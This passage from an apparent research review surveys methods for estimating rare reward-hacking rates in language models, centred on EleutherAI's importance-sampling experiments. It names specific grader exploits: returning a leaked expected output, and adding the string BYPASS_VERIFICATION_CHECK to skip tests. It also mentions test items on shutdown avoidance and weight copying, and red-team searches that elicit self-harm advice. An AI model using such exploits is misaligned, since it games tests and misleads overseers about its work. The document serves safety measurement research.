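Newer methods try to avoid some of these difficulties. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that text is hard to search in small steps because it is discrete, and runs an adaptive rare-event sampler on activations instead. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate all text with the original model. At intervals, their method shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. Such methods typically split a promising beginning into several copies and divide its weight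 among them, so they avoid multiplying probability ratios between two models over many tokens. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large models and no extra training. For reward hacking, promising beginnings may be hard to recognise, since a rollout may look entirely honest until the model writes the exploit.

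## Did importance sampling measure reward hacking before it became common?

EleutherAI tested importance sampling on reward hacking in 2026, and the method greatly underestimated the hack rate early in training. At the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), it estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while plain sampling found hacks at about 3 in 10,000. The two estimates roughly agreed only once the model was hacking often. The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level because it predicted which exploits the model would adopt, though the researchers thought this test was too easy.

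### Coding problems with flawed graders

The test problems come from djinn, a library the group built. Each problem has two graders, one with a deliberate flaw and one without, and a rollout counts as a hack if its code passes the flawed grader and fails the secure one. The library has 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. In one type, the grader gives the expected output to any function that accepts it as an extra argument, and the exploit returns it. In another, the grader skips every test if the code contains the string BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK, so adding a comment with that string is enough. In a harder type, the program must search the memory of the function that called it for the expected answer.

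Each problem description includes a hint that a model could use to work out the exploit. A language model wrote most of the hints, in the form of evaluation notes, debugging output or file listings. According to EleutherAI's earlier post, they were meant to look as if they belonged in the description. The researchers also dropped every problem that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, could solve. Hack rates on djinn are probably much higher than on ordinary coding tasks, because the problems are hard to solve honestly and the hints point to the exploits.

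Of the 26 types, 14 are for training, with 674 problems, and 12 are held out for testing, with 611. The team discarded two of the held-out types because their problems were poor. Two of the remaining ten, hard-coding the expected outputs and running so slowly that the grader accepts the code, often result from bad programming rather than intent, so the main analyses use the other eight.

### Why the team used fine-tuning

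The subject model, whose hack rate the team wanted to measure, was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The team used supervised fine-tuning to train it to reproduce example exploits. Reinforcement learning would have been more realistic, but in EleutherAI's earlier runs, Qwen3 models had been slow to hack unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the "hacks" in those runs were honest but buggy attempts that passed because the grader had too few tests.

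Fine-tuning on exploits worked better, at least with GPT-OSS. In the earlier experiments, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B each found about 35% of unfamiliar exploits when prompted to look for them. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Fine-tuning also gave a smoother learning curve and let the team run many more experiments.

The study used fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards hacking at every step regardless of what the model would have produced itself, whereas reinforcement learning can't strengthen hacking until the model samples a hack. The experiment can therefore test whether importance sampling measures a rising hack rate, but not whether it can predict which reinforcement learning runs will discover an exploit.

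There is also some doubt about which data the subject model was trained on. According to most of EleutherAI's account, it was trained on the 14 training types, so any hacking on the other types is generalisation. However, the passage on training settings lists the test split of 611 problems, and the reported number of steps per pass through the data fits that split better. If the subject model did train on the exploits that the team later measured, the rise in hacking was direct learning. The comparison between estimated and counted rates is informative in either case.

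### Borrowed reasoning as a proposal

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. EleutherAI assumed that when hacks are rare, such a model is most likely to produce one by thinking about the exploit first. If so, a prefill that starts the model thinking about the exploit should make hacks common, and importance weights can correct for the prefill. It is hard to find prefills that lead to hacks and that the model might plausibly have written itself.

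The team addressed this with a technique it calls reasoning interpolation. It fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the donor, on the held-out exploits, with no reasoning between each question and its exploit. It then had the donor solve the same problems with reasoning. The donor still hacked about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally stated the intention to do so. Because the fine-tuning never trained the reasoning directly, the team hoped the donor would still reason in the subject model's style while working toward an exploit. The team took the first few words of reasoning from the donor's successful hacks, placed them at the start of the subject's reasoning and let the subject continue.

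The importance weight is the prefill's probability under the subject divided by its probability under the donor. The subject writes everything after the prefill, so the probabilities of the later tokens cancel, as they do when Angell and colleagues switch back to the original model partway through an answer. Because the team kept only successful hacks, the denominator should be the donor's probability of writing that prefill given that it went on to hack. The team used the simpler figure after finding, on a subset of problems, that the correction was a factor of between 0.78 and 1.24, which is far too small to explain the errors described below.

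The team compared this with prefills from two other sources. For the first, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question and a working exploit and had it write plausible reasoning that led from one to the other. The second was a donor from a different model family, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The exploit usually didn't appear until at least halfway through Qwen's reasoning, so the team had a language model find where it first appeared and started the prefill there.

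The table gives the results at the first checkpoint. A log-probability closer to zero means the subject was more likely to write the prefill itself.

| Source of prefill | Log-probability, 5 words | Hack rate, 5 words | Log-probability, 100 words | Hack rate, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS donor | −15.8 | 4.1% | −145.9 | 18.6% |
| Qwen donor | −44.5 | 3.8% | −264.9 | 3.8% |
| Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | −327.9 | 0.9% |

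Five-word prefills from the GPT-OSS donor raised the hack rate to 4.1%, more than a hundred times the rate without a prefill. They were also much more likely under the subject model than the alternatives were. A typical five-word prefill from Claude was about 400,000 times less likely.

Even so, a log-probability of −15.8 means the subject opens its reasoning that way about once in seven million rollouts. If it then hacks 4.1% of the time, that opening adds about 6 in a billion to the total hack rate. Importance sampling has to add up such contributions over every opening that can lead to a hack, and the donor supplies only a sample of them. Longer prefills produce more hacks but are much less likely to occur naturally. The team found that shorter prefills generally gave higher estimates, provided they produced any hacks.

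### The estimates beside the counts

EleutherAI checked the estimates by counting hacks under plain sampling, with 64 rollouts per problem at the first five checkpoints below and three at the rest.

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Plain sampling | Estimate ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.017 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.00001 |
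| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 0.028 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the two columns before it. For checkpoints 6 and 25, the team published ratios one-tenth as large, which do not match its own rates.

The first counted rate is uncertain because it comes from only the two hacks mentioned earlier, but even the bottom of its 95% interval is about 8,000 times the importance-sampling estimate. Underestimating the rate is dangerous. At the estimated rate of 3 in a billion, a training run of a million rollouts would have 0.003 expected hacks, and the chance of any hack would be well below 5%. At the counted rate, the same run would have about 290 expected hacks.

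The early estimates were also very noisy. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the counted rate rose by half. The team generated only one to three completions for each combination of problem, checkpoint and prefill length, and each early estimate typically depended on one to ten hacks with very different weights.

Importance sampling seems to do better on the four exploit types for which plain sampling found no hacks before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, the estimate for these types was 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ and the counted rate was 9.9 × 10⁻⁴. But the comparison covers only 62 problems, or about 4,000 plain rollouts, so the counted rate comes from about four hacks. At the three earlier checkpoints, the count was zero, which only puts the rate below about 8 in 10,000. The estimates were 1.7 × 10⁻¹², 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, all compatible with the count. The team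 therefore leaves open whether the method gains or loses accuracy when hacks are too rare to count.

At checkpoint 6, importance sampling gave a higher estimate for the four late types than for all types together, even though every hack that plain sampling had found by then belonged to the other types. This suggests that the estimates were wrong about which exploits were likely, as well as how likely they were.

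From checkpoint 76 on, the two methods agree to within a factor of about four, but by then the model was hacking in at least 35% of rollouts. At 35%, ten plain rollouts give a relative error of about 43%, so importance sampling is unnecessary.

### What an estimate above 1 means

The last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen because each estimate is an average of weights, and a weight exceeds 1 whenever the subject model is more likely than the donor to write the prefill.

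There is a limit to how far this should happen. If the proposal covers everything the subject might write, the average weight over all draws, hacks or not, has an expected value of exactly 1:

Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] = Σ P(y) = 1.

The estimate of 1.4 at checkpoint 76 counts only the weights of hacks, so the average weight over all draws must have been at least 1.4. Either a few heavily weighted prefills were drawn more often than they should have been, or the donor probabilities in the denominators were too low. Correcting for the team's selection of successful donor traces would not bring the estimate below 1, because dividing by the largest factor the team measured, 1.24, still leaves 1.13. An estimate above 1 therefore shows that the calculation has not converged, and it is weak evidence of how often the model hacks.

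The same average can also reveal the opposite problem. If it is far below 1, the sampled prefills have missed most of the ways the subject model normally starts its reasoning. At the first checkpoint, the weights on hacks averaged well under one in a million, so this check would probably have flagged the problem. Capping estimates at 1, or dividing by the total weight to keep them in range, would hide this warning sign without adding the missing openings.

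### Accidental and deliberate hacks

To find out what the prefills had missed, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind hacks from plain sampling for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in 75% of these traces at checkpoint 6, 62.5% at checkpoint 15 and 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Where a word did appear, the median position was 98.9% of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 6, 74% at checkpoint 15 and 41% at checkpoint 44.

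Checkpoint 6 provides little evidence, because the 75% is three traces out of four and the median position must come from the remaining one. Checkpoint 15 provides better evidence, with 35 of 56 traces free of exploit words. The team concludes that early hacks looked accidental, the result of innocent reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, and that hacks looked deliberate only later in training.

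This explains why the early estimates were so low. The donor often mentioned the exploit within its first four words, so the prefills made deliberate hacks common, but at first the subject mostly hacked by accident. As in the invented example with two routes, the proposal favoured the rare route and almost never sampled the usual one. As the subject's hacks became more deliberate, its reasoning grew more like the donor's and the estimates rose towards the counts.

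Better prefills might not solve the problem, because an accidental hack starts out like any honest attempt. If the proposal supplied such an opening, the subject would presumably still hack only about three times in 10,000, which is no better than plain sampling. A prefill can raise the hit rate only if some openings are much more likely than others to end in a hack. The team therefore takes the result as a bad sign for prefix-based methods in general. The result is also relevant to any proposal that steers only the first few words.

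It is less clear how accidental these hacks were. The two at the first checkpoint used a leaked argument and a magic string, and the team had classified both as exploits that require the model to reason about the flaw. The hints may explain this, since a model that takes a hint for part of the specification could add the magic comment without intending to cheat. The keyword search is also crude. It would miss reasoning such as "the checker passes in the expected value, so return that", which describes an exploit without using any suspicious word, and it might flag a trace just for quoting BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK. Reading the 56 traces from checkpoint 15 would probably show how accidental the hacks were.

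### What the trend predicted

EleutherAI also tested whether the estimates could give early warning even if they were too high or too low. It tried to predict from the first two or three checkpoints whether the hack rate for a given exploit type would pass 10% at any point before the end of training. For each type, it fitted a line to the estimates against the logarithm of the checkpoint number and used the slope as the score. It did the same for a control model that was trained on ordinary coding and mathematical data and never learned to hack.

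The 16 cases are eight exploit types in each of two models, an exploit-trained model and a control. Six cases were positive, all from the exploit-trained model. The ten negatives were all eight types in the control model and the two types that stayed under 10% in the exploit-trained model. (The methods passage also describes a second control, trained on "misaligned" data, but 16 cases can include only one control.) The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.

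| Basis for the prediction | First two checkpoints | First three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, GPT-OSS donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Importance sampling, Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, Claude prefills | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of ready-made exploits, no reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team's own method clearly beats the alternatives, but its AUCs are less impressive than they look. Six positives and ten negatives make 60 pairs, and in 48 of them the negative comes from the control model. A score that separated the exploit-trained model from the control, but carried no information about individual exploits, would rank those 48 pairs correctly and, on average, half of the other 12. Its AUC would be 54/60, or 0.90, the same as the method's result with two checkpoints. The AUC of 1.0 with three checkpoints also requires the two negatives from the exploit-trained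 model to rank below all six positives, which has a 1 in 28 probability of happening by chance.

The researchers make the same criticism in general terms. Their experiment mainly separated a model trained on exploits from one trained on unrelated material, whereas a developer needs to know whether a model will start hacking during a single reinforcement learning run. The training exploits also resembled the test exploits in style and format, while the control data did not. The researchers chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no other. They say two negative cases from the exploit-trained model are too few for a confident conclusion.

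Some evidence suggests that the trend added information that plain sampling lacked. Four of the eight types produced no hacks in plain sampling until at least checkpoint 25. Only two types stayed under 10%, so at least two of these four must later have exceeded it. Plain sampling would have counted zero hacks for those types at the first three checkpoints, as it would for a model that would never hack, but the slope of the importance-sampling estimates ranked them correctly. How much this improves on plain counting overall is unknown, because the published comparison has no AUC for counted rates.

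With these prefills, importance sampling in effect measures how likely the model is to think about an exploit from the start and then use it. That probability was rising well before deliberate hacking became common, so its slope could serve as a warning. But it was only a small part of the early hack rate, so its level made hacking look rarer than it was. A model whose hacks stayed accidental could hack more and more often without the slope showing it.

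The method also requires examples of the exploit in advance. The team trained the donor on the same exploit types it wanted to predict. A developer would have no examples of a grader flaw that nobody has noticed, and would have to hope that the trend for known exploits also applies to it.

### The stronger search that the team did not run

EleutherAI acknowledges that it left out a strong competitor, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write prefills. That model would earn more reward for prefills that are more probable under the subject model and lead to hacks more often. EleutherAI thinks this approach would probably find more natural prefills but take much more compute, and suggests starting from the donor's reasoning.

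The idea is close to the propensity bound, a method that Neil Chowdhury, Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt of the nonprofit lab Transluce introduced in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, summarises the work in its profile of the lab. The researchers train agents to write realistic user prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found, for example, ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

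Training such an agent is difficult because the behaviour is so rare that nearly every attempt earns nothing. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a conference talk, explains that the team samples from a separate proposal model to get a smoother reward, which is a mathematical lower bound on the behaviour's rate. The identity behind importance sampling gives a simple bound of this kind. If the proposal Q produces only hacks, the hack rate p is the average of the weights P(y)/Q(y). The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

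log p ≥ average over Q of log[P(y)/Q(y)].

Every draw is now informative, because a hack scores higher the more likely the original model was to write it. An agent that raises the bound is therefore looking for the most probable hacks, which the donor's prefills failed to reach. The bound equals the true rate only when Q is the ideal proposal. If Q covers one unlikely exploit and misses a common one, the bound still holds but is far too low. Such a method can show that a model hacks often enough to worry about, but not that the rate is low enough to ignore, which is what a developer wants to know before a long training run.

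A search also optimises against the judge. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 unexpected behaviour patterns, reports that automated search often exploited gaps in the judge's rubric. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. On djinn, an agent with the same incentive might learn to elicit ordinary bugs that happen to pass a flawed grader. Once their search had found a prompt, Chowdhury and colleagues used plain sampling to estimate the behaviour's rate, drawing many more responses from the model. That works for the patterns they describe, some of which appear in about 1% of responses, but it would take a lot of compute for much rarer ones.

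Influencing the whole rollout instead of its opening might take less compute. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) runs the target model twice at each token, once normally and once with a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and favours tokens that are likely in both runs. This requires no training and no access beyond the model's next-token probabilities. Together with a procedure that revises the user's messages, it raised the average score for encouraging self-harm in Qwen3.5-4B from 51% to 100% without making the responses less probable under the original model. Since it acts on every token, it could in principle reach hacks that begin late in the reasoning. But it is a tool for finding examples, and its tests did not include reward hacking. It also blocks any token whose probability under the original model is too low, so an importance-sampling estimate built on it would leave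 out every hack that contains such a token.

Proposals based on gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output, are harder to adapt to reward hacking. Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced two of these, ITGIS and MHIS, to search for inputs that make a small language model produce a particular rare token. EleutherAI discusses both but mistakenly credits them to "Roger and Grosse (2025)". A reward hack is a complete program that follows a long stretch of reasoning, so it is not obvious which token's score the gradient should be used to raise.

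If a search could reliably find a model's most probable hacks, developers could train against them before they became common. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) proposes a similar method for undesirable outputs in general. It uses a learned proposal to find low-reward outputs and adds a term to ordinary reinforcement learning that makes them less likely. Applying it to reward hacks would require a separate judge, because the flawed grader gives them high rewards. EleutherAI rules out using its own prefills for this purpose because they routinely miss the most likely hacks. Training against the hacks the prefills do find would suppress deliberate hacks, but most of the early hacks in EleutherAI's experiment were not deliberate.

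## Can a rare rate be forecast from cases where the behaviour is common?

Importance sampling fails when the proposal misses the hacks that the original model would produce, as happened with EleutherAI's prefills. Extrapolation also uses cases where the behaviour is common enough to count. A tester measures how often it occurs in those cases, finds a trend, and extends it to cases where the behaviour is rare.

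Researchers have tried to forecast rare rates in two ways. Extrapolation across prompts uses one model's rates on a few hundred prompts to predict the highest rate among many thousands. A developer could use it to judge whether a large training set is likely to contain a problem that elicits hacking. Extrapolation across models uses the rates of altered versions of a model that misbehave often to predict the original model's rate on the same prompt. As of December 2026, neither method seems to have a published test on reward hacking, so the evidence comes from harmful requests, multiple-choice questions and insecure code. The closest work is EleutherAI's trend over training checkpoints, which predicted which exploits would spread but not how often they would occur.

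### The highest rate among many prompts

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the test prompts to forecast how the model will behave on the larger set, assuming that both sets come from the same distribution. For each test prompt, the paper measures the elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. For reward hacking, p is the hack rate on a single prompt.

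Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. A test set of 1,000 prompts gives a fair idea of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) lies beyond the data. To extend the trend, Jones and colleagues turn each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and 0.99 has a score of 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a line through the scores never gives a probability above 1.

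The reason for expecting a line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its central theorems concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the family called Gumbel. In that case the share S of prompts scoring above ψ shrinks exponentially in the upper tail, and its logarithm is a straight line:

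log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

The argument for Gumbel is an analogy with language-model scaling laws, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching more prompts for a high probability of the behaviour is a little like optimising for longer. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but the line still has to be checked against data for each behaviour.

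The fit uses the ten highest scores in the test set. With m test prompts, the i-th highest score has an estimated S of about i/m, and ordinary least squares gives a and b. One prompt in n exceeds Q(n), so S equals 1/n there, and solving for the score gives

forecast score = −(log n + b)/a.

Undoing the transformation, p = exp(−exp(−score)), gives the forecast probability. (The original paper prints the formula with the sign of b reversed.)

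Suppose one coding problem in 100 has a hack rate above 0.0045%, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 0.67%. For these rates p, −log p is 10 and 5, so a tenfold increase in prompts halves −log p. If this pattern continues, the next two values are 2.5 and 1.25, so one problem in 10,000 would have a hack rate above 8%, and one in 100,000 would have a rate above 29%.

### How close the forecasts came

The main experiments used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the share of prompts whose probability exceeded a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once. They compared their method, which fits a line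 to the ten highest scores, with fitting a normal curve to all the scores.

A separate experiment used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Here the prompts were about 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model), and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose the misaligned option.

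The table gives the typical error as a factor, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one fixed harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts where a keyword's probability passes a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
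| Chance of the fixed sentence at least once in 10,000 to 500,000 answers | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The factor of 47 is an average over very uneven results. In that experiment, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 cut the typical error nearly fivefold. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the line produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

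The forecast errors for misaligned choices are small partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a test prompt already has a probability above 0.5, the highest probability in a larger set can be at most twice that. When every test prompt was below 0.5, the line's forecast was typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the normal curve's by a factor of 1.9.

The first three rows of the table also use a proxy. To get exact probabilities from one pass through the model, Jones and colleagues scored one fixed sentence for each substance, or one keyword in that sentence given the words before it. An answer that listed the same ingredients in the opposite order would not count. The proxy is even worse for reward hacking, because the same exploit can appear in countless programs with different variable names, comments and surrounding code. EleutherAI tried a similar proxy, the log-probability of ready-made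 exploits, and the resulting predictions were no better than guessing.

Jones and colleagues checked the proxy by sampling real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 per prompt, and counting those that contained the keyword anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for reusing the highest rate in the test set as the forecast. This is encouraging, but 100 answers per prompt are too few to measure a rate much below 1%, so the check covers behaviour that was already fairly common on the worst prompts.

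### Prompts of a kind the test set missed

A straight-line forecast from ten points can also be wrong because the test set omits some kinds of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into several parts. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high, and curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test set makes the forecast too low, sometimes by a very large factor, because the line is fitted only to the other kinds.

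One test of the method used 85,601 real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment size, by a factor of between 5 and 246 at the model's worst size. Forty-four prompts is a small test set, and choosing the worst size makes the errors look as large as possible. With 1,000 to 25,000 test prompts from a similar collection, the forecasts for one model were on average too high or too low depending on the size of the set.

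A test set can miss whole kinds of prompt, which is a serious concern for reward hacking because hacks cluster in a few problems. All the shortcuts that Jiang and colleagues found under their neutral prompt came from ten of 125 problems. Suppose that one problem in 1,000 has a grader flaw that the model readily exploits. A test set of 500 problems would have a 61% chance of containing no such problems, while a training set of 100,000 would contain about 100.

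Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its worst scores fall on the forecast line. On the toxic prompts, a gentle version of this training cut the squared error to about a third. It would be an odd way to estimate a hack rate before training, because it changes the model being tested. A model can also learn to lower a score without becoming safer.

To use the method on reward hacking, a tester needs hack rates above zero for at least ten prompts, because a rate of zero has no finite score. The 125 problems just mentioned, with 32 rollouts each, gave exactly ten. But those ten were the top 8% of the set, which is not an extreme tail, and the smallest nonzero rate that 32 rollouts can show is about 3%. If every problem had a hack rate around 10⁻⁵, plain sampling with a practical number of rollouts would give no scores to fit.

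Using the line to forecast for a larger set therefore requires first measuring small rates on individual prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling for this, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also proposes feeding better single-prompt estimates into Jones and colleagues' forecast. Angell and colleagues did much the same, using importance-sampling estimates to predict the worst case over new queries. In a training run the prompts are usually known in advance, so a forecast is mainly useful when there are too many to sample each one heavily.

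Pernice and Aranguri raise the more basic objection that the line may reflect differences between the prompts in a dataset more than variation in a model's outputs in a given situation. If so, a new set of prompts could produce a different line for the same model, and no such line would give the hack rate on a particular coding problem.

### From an altered model back to the original

Pernice, of MIT, and Aranguri, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published their own method in 2026 under the title *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They call it Logit Path Extrapolation. It needs a second version of the model in which the behaviour is common, and it mixes the logits of the two:

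mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × altered logits.

The mixed model is the original model at α = 1 and the altered one at α = 0. To write an answer, the sampler computes both models' logits for the next token, mixes them according to α, draws a token, gives it to both models and repeats. The tester counts how often the behaviour occurs at several values of α. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate is roughly a straight line in α as long as the rate is not close to 1. They fit the line to points where the rate is below 50% and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

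A straight line is reasonable in the simplified case where a single token either begins a hack or does not. Mixing logits then makes the log-odds of hacking, log(p/(1 − p)), exactly linear in α. When p is small, the odds nearly equal p, so log p is nearly linear too. When p is close to 1, log p can barely rise and the curve flattens, so the fit leaves those points out. A real rollout involves many tokens, and there the linear relationship has been observed but is not guaranteed.

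In an invented case, a mixed model hacks in 30% of rollouts at α = 0.5 and in 3% at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each 0.2, and from 0.7 to 1 there are one and a half such steps, so the forecast is

0.03 × 10^(−1.5) ≈ 0.00095, or about 1 in 1,000.

Fitting the log-odds instead gives 0.0006, so the choice of scale matters somewhat, but sampling noise matters more. If each rate comes from 100 rollouts, the 3% is only three hacks, and the forecast raises any relative error in that figure to the power 2.5. One hack instead of three would give a forecast of 0.00006, and six would give 0.005. The forecast's standard error is about a factor of four. More points along the path would help, as would points closer to α = 1, though hacks are harder to find there.

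### Thirty times fewer rollouts, for ranking

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Their altered version was an "abliterated" copy, with the refusal direction removed, the same direction that Angell and colleagues used for steering. For each request, the procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards 0 in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts per step, until the model complies in at least half of them. It then moves back towards 1 with up to 100 rollouts per step, stops when no rollout complies, and fits the line.

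Pernice and Aranguri tested the methods only on requests that the original model had refused in each of 100 rollouts. They divided these requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 rollouts, and measured how well each method separated the two groups. Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same AUC as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too high. The result therefore shows that the method can pick out the requests most likely to fail, which helps in deciding where to sample further, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates are right. Plain sampling is also a weak baseline here. With a small budget, it finds no failures on nearly all the requests that rarely fail, so they tie at zero, and a method that only broke those ties sensibly would do better.

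The fit leaves out any point with no hits, which probably biases the rates upwards. If the true rate at some α is 0.3%, then 100 rollouts have a 26% chance of including at least one hit, and when they do, the recorded rate is at least 1%. Keeping such points and dropping the zeros makes the fitted line too shallow.

Logit Path Extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling, but the comparison used a crude proposal. Pernice and Aranguri drew whole answers from the fully abliterated model and reweighted them, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned their proposal to keep the weights from varying too much. A method that uses the whole path between two models may still outperform a tuned proposal, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would.

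### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

Logit Path Extrapolation stays between its two models. An earlier method, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), compares a model before and after some stage of training and goes past the later one:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before), with α > 0.

This exaggerates whatever the training changed, so the tester doesn't need a model that misbehaves often, or even to guess what the misbehaviour will be.

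Aranguri and his colleague Thomas McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers in about 1 in 10,000 rollouts, and the amplified version did so in 1 in 30. In another experiment, they trained OLMo 2 1B with reinforcement learning. After 5% of the training run, the model still refused a particular harmful request in all of 50,000 rollouts, but the amplified version complied in 1 in 25. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied in 1 in 100.

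A reward-hacking version would amplify the difference between the starting model and an early checkpoint, then look for exploits in the resulting rollouts. This might give warning of an exploit that nobody had thought of. It cannot help before training begins, because there is no difference to amplify. The published example covers only one request, on which behaviour did change, so it doesn't show how often amplification would raise false alarms.

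The amplified rate does not estimate any rate in the real model. In the OLMo example, the amplified rate was 4%, while the unamplified rate was too low to see at that checkpoint and 1% at the end of training. Goodfire describes the method as a tool for detecting behaviours and notes that it would overestimate how common they are. Using it to measure the real rate requires a way to infer the rate at α = 0, where there is no amplification, from the amplified results.

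### A test of the rate itself

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) study models fine-tuned to write secure code. In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to complete a function that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the test's running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand rollouts typically contain no failure.

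Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by running the fine-tuning in reverse, along a path that starts at the fine-tuned model, passes through the base model and continues beyond it. In the main example, they first measured the failure rate at four points far along this path, using 4,096 rollouts in total, and extended a straight line back to the fine-tuned model. The forecast was within a factor of about 2.5 of a direct count that took roughly 87 times as many rollouts. They admit that this accuracy was partly luck, since they had picked the four points by eye.

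Their finished method needs labels at only one point on the path, because it gets the slope from token probabilities. For every possible next token, let d be its log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned one. Moving further along the path makes a token more likely if its d is above the average for that position, with the average taken over the amplified model's next-token probabilities. Adding up d minus this average over all the tokens of a rollout tells us how fast that rollout's log-probability changes along the path. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing rollouts, so the slope of its logarithm is the average of these sums over the failures in the sample. The forecast is then

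rate at target = rate at measured point × e^(slope × distance),

where the distance is negative because the target lies back towards the fine-tuned model. The method picks the measuring point from a preliminary set of rollouts that need no judge, by tracking how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the base model's. It also computes an importance-sampling estimate from the same labelled rollouts.

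The test compared estimates with direct counts on 41 targets. The median ratio of estimate to count was close to 1, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three. The rates went down to about 10⁻⁵, and each estimate used up to about 1,000 labelled rollouts plus the unlabelled ones. These results are the best evidence available that extrapolation across models can recover both a rate and a ranking. However, they come from short pieces of code, and a parser can recognise the failure in the main example without the judging errors that affect reward-hacking counts.

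The results also depended on how many ways the code could fail. Importance sampling was more accurate than the line on single expressions, which fail in one way. Whole function bodies can fail in several ways, and the amplified model did not always fail in the ways the target model did. Importance sampling then made some large errors, which the line avoided when the measuring point was well short of saturation.

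### When another route dominates in the original model

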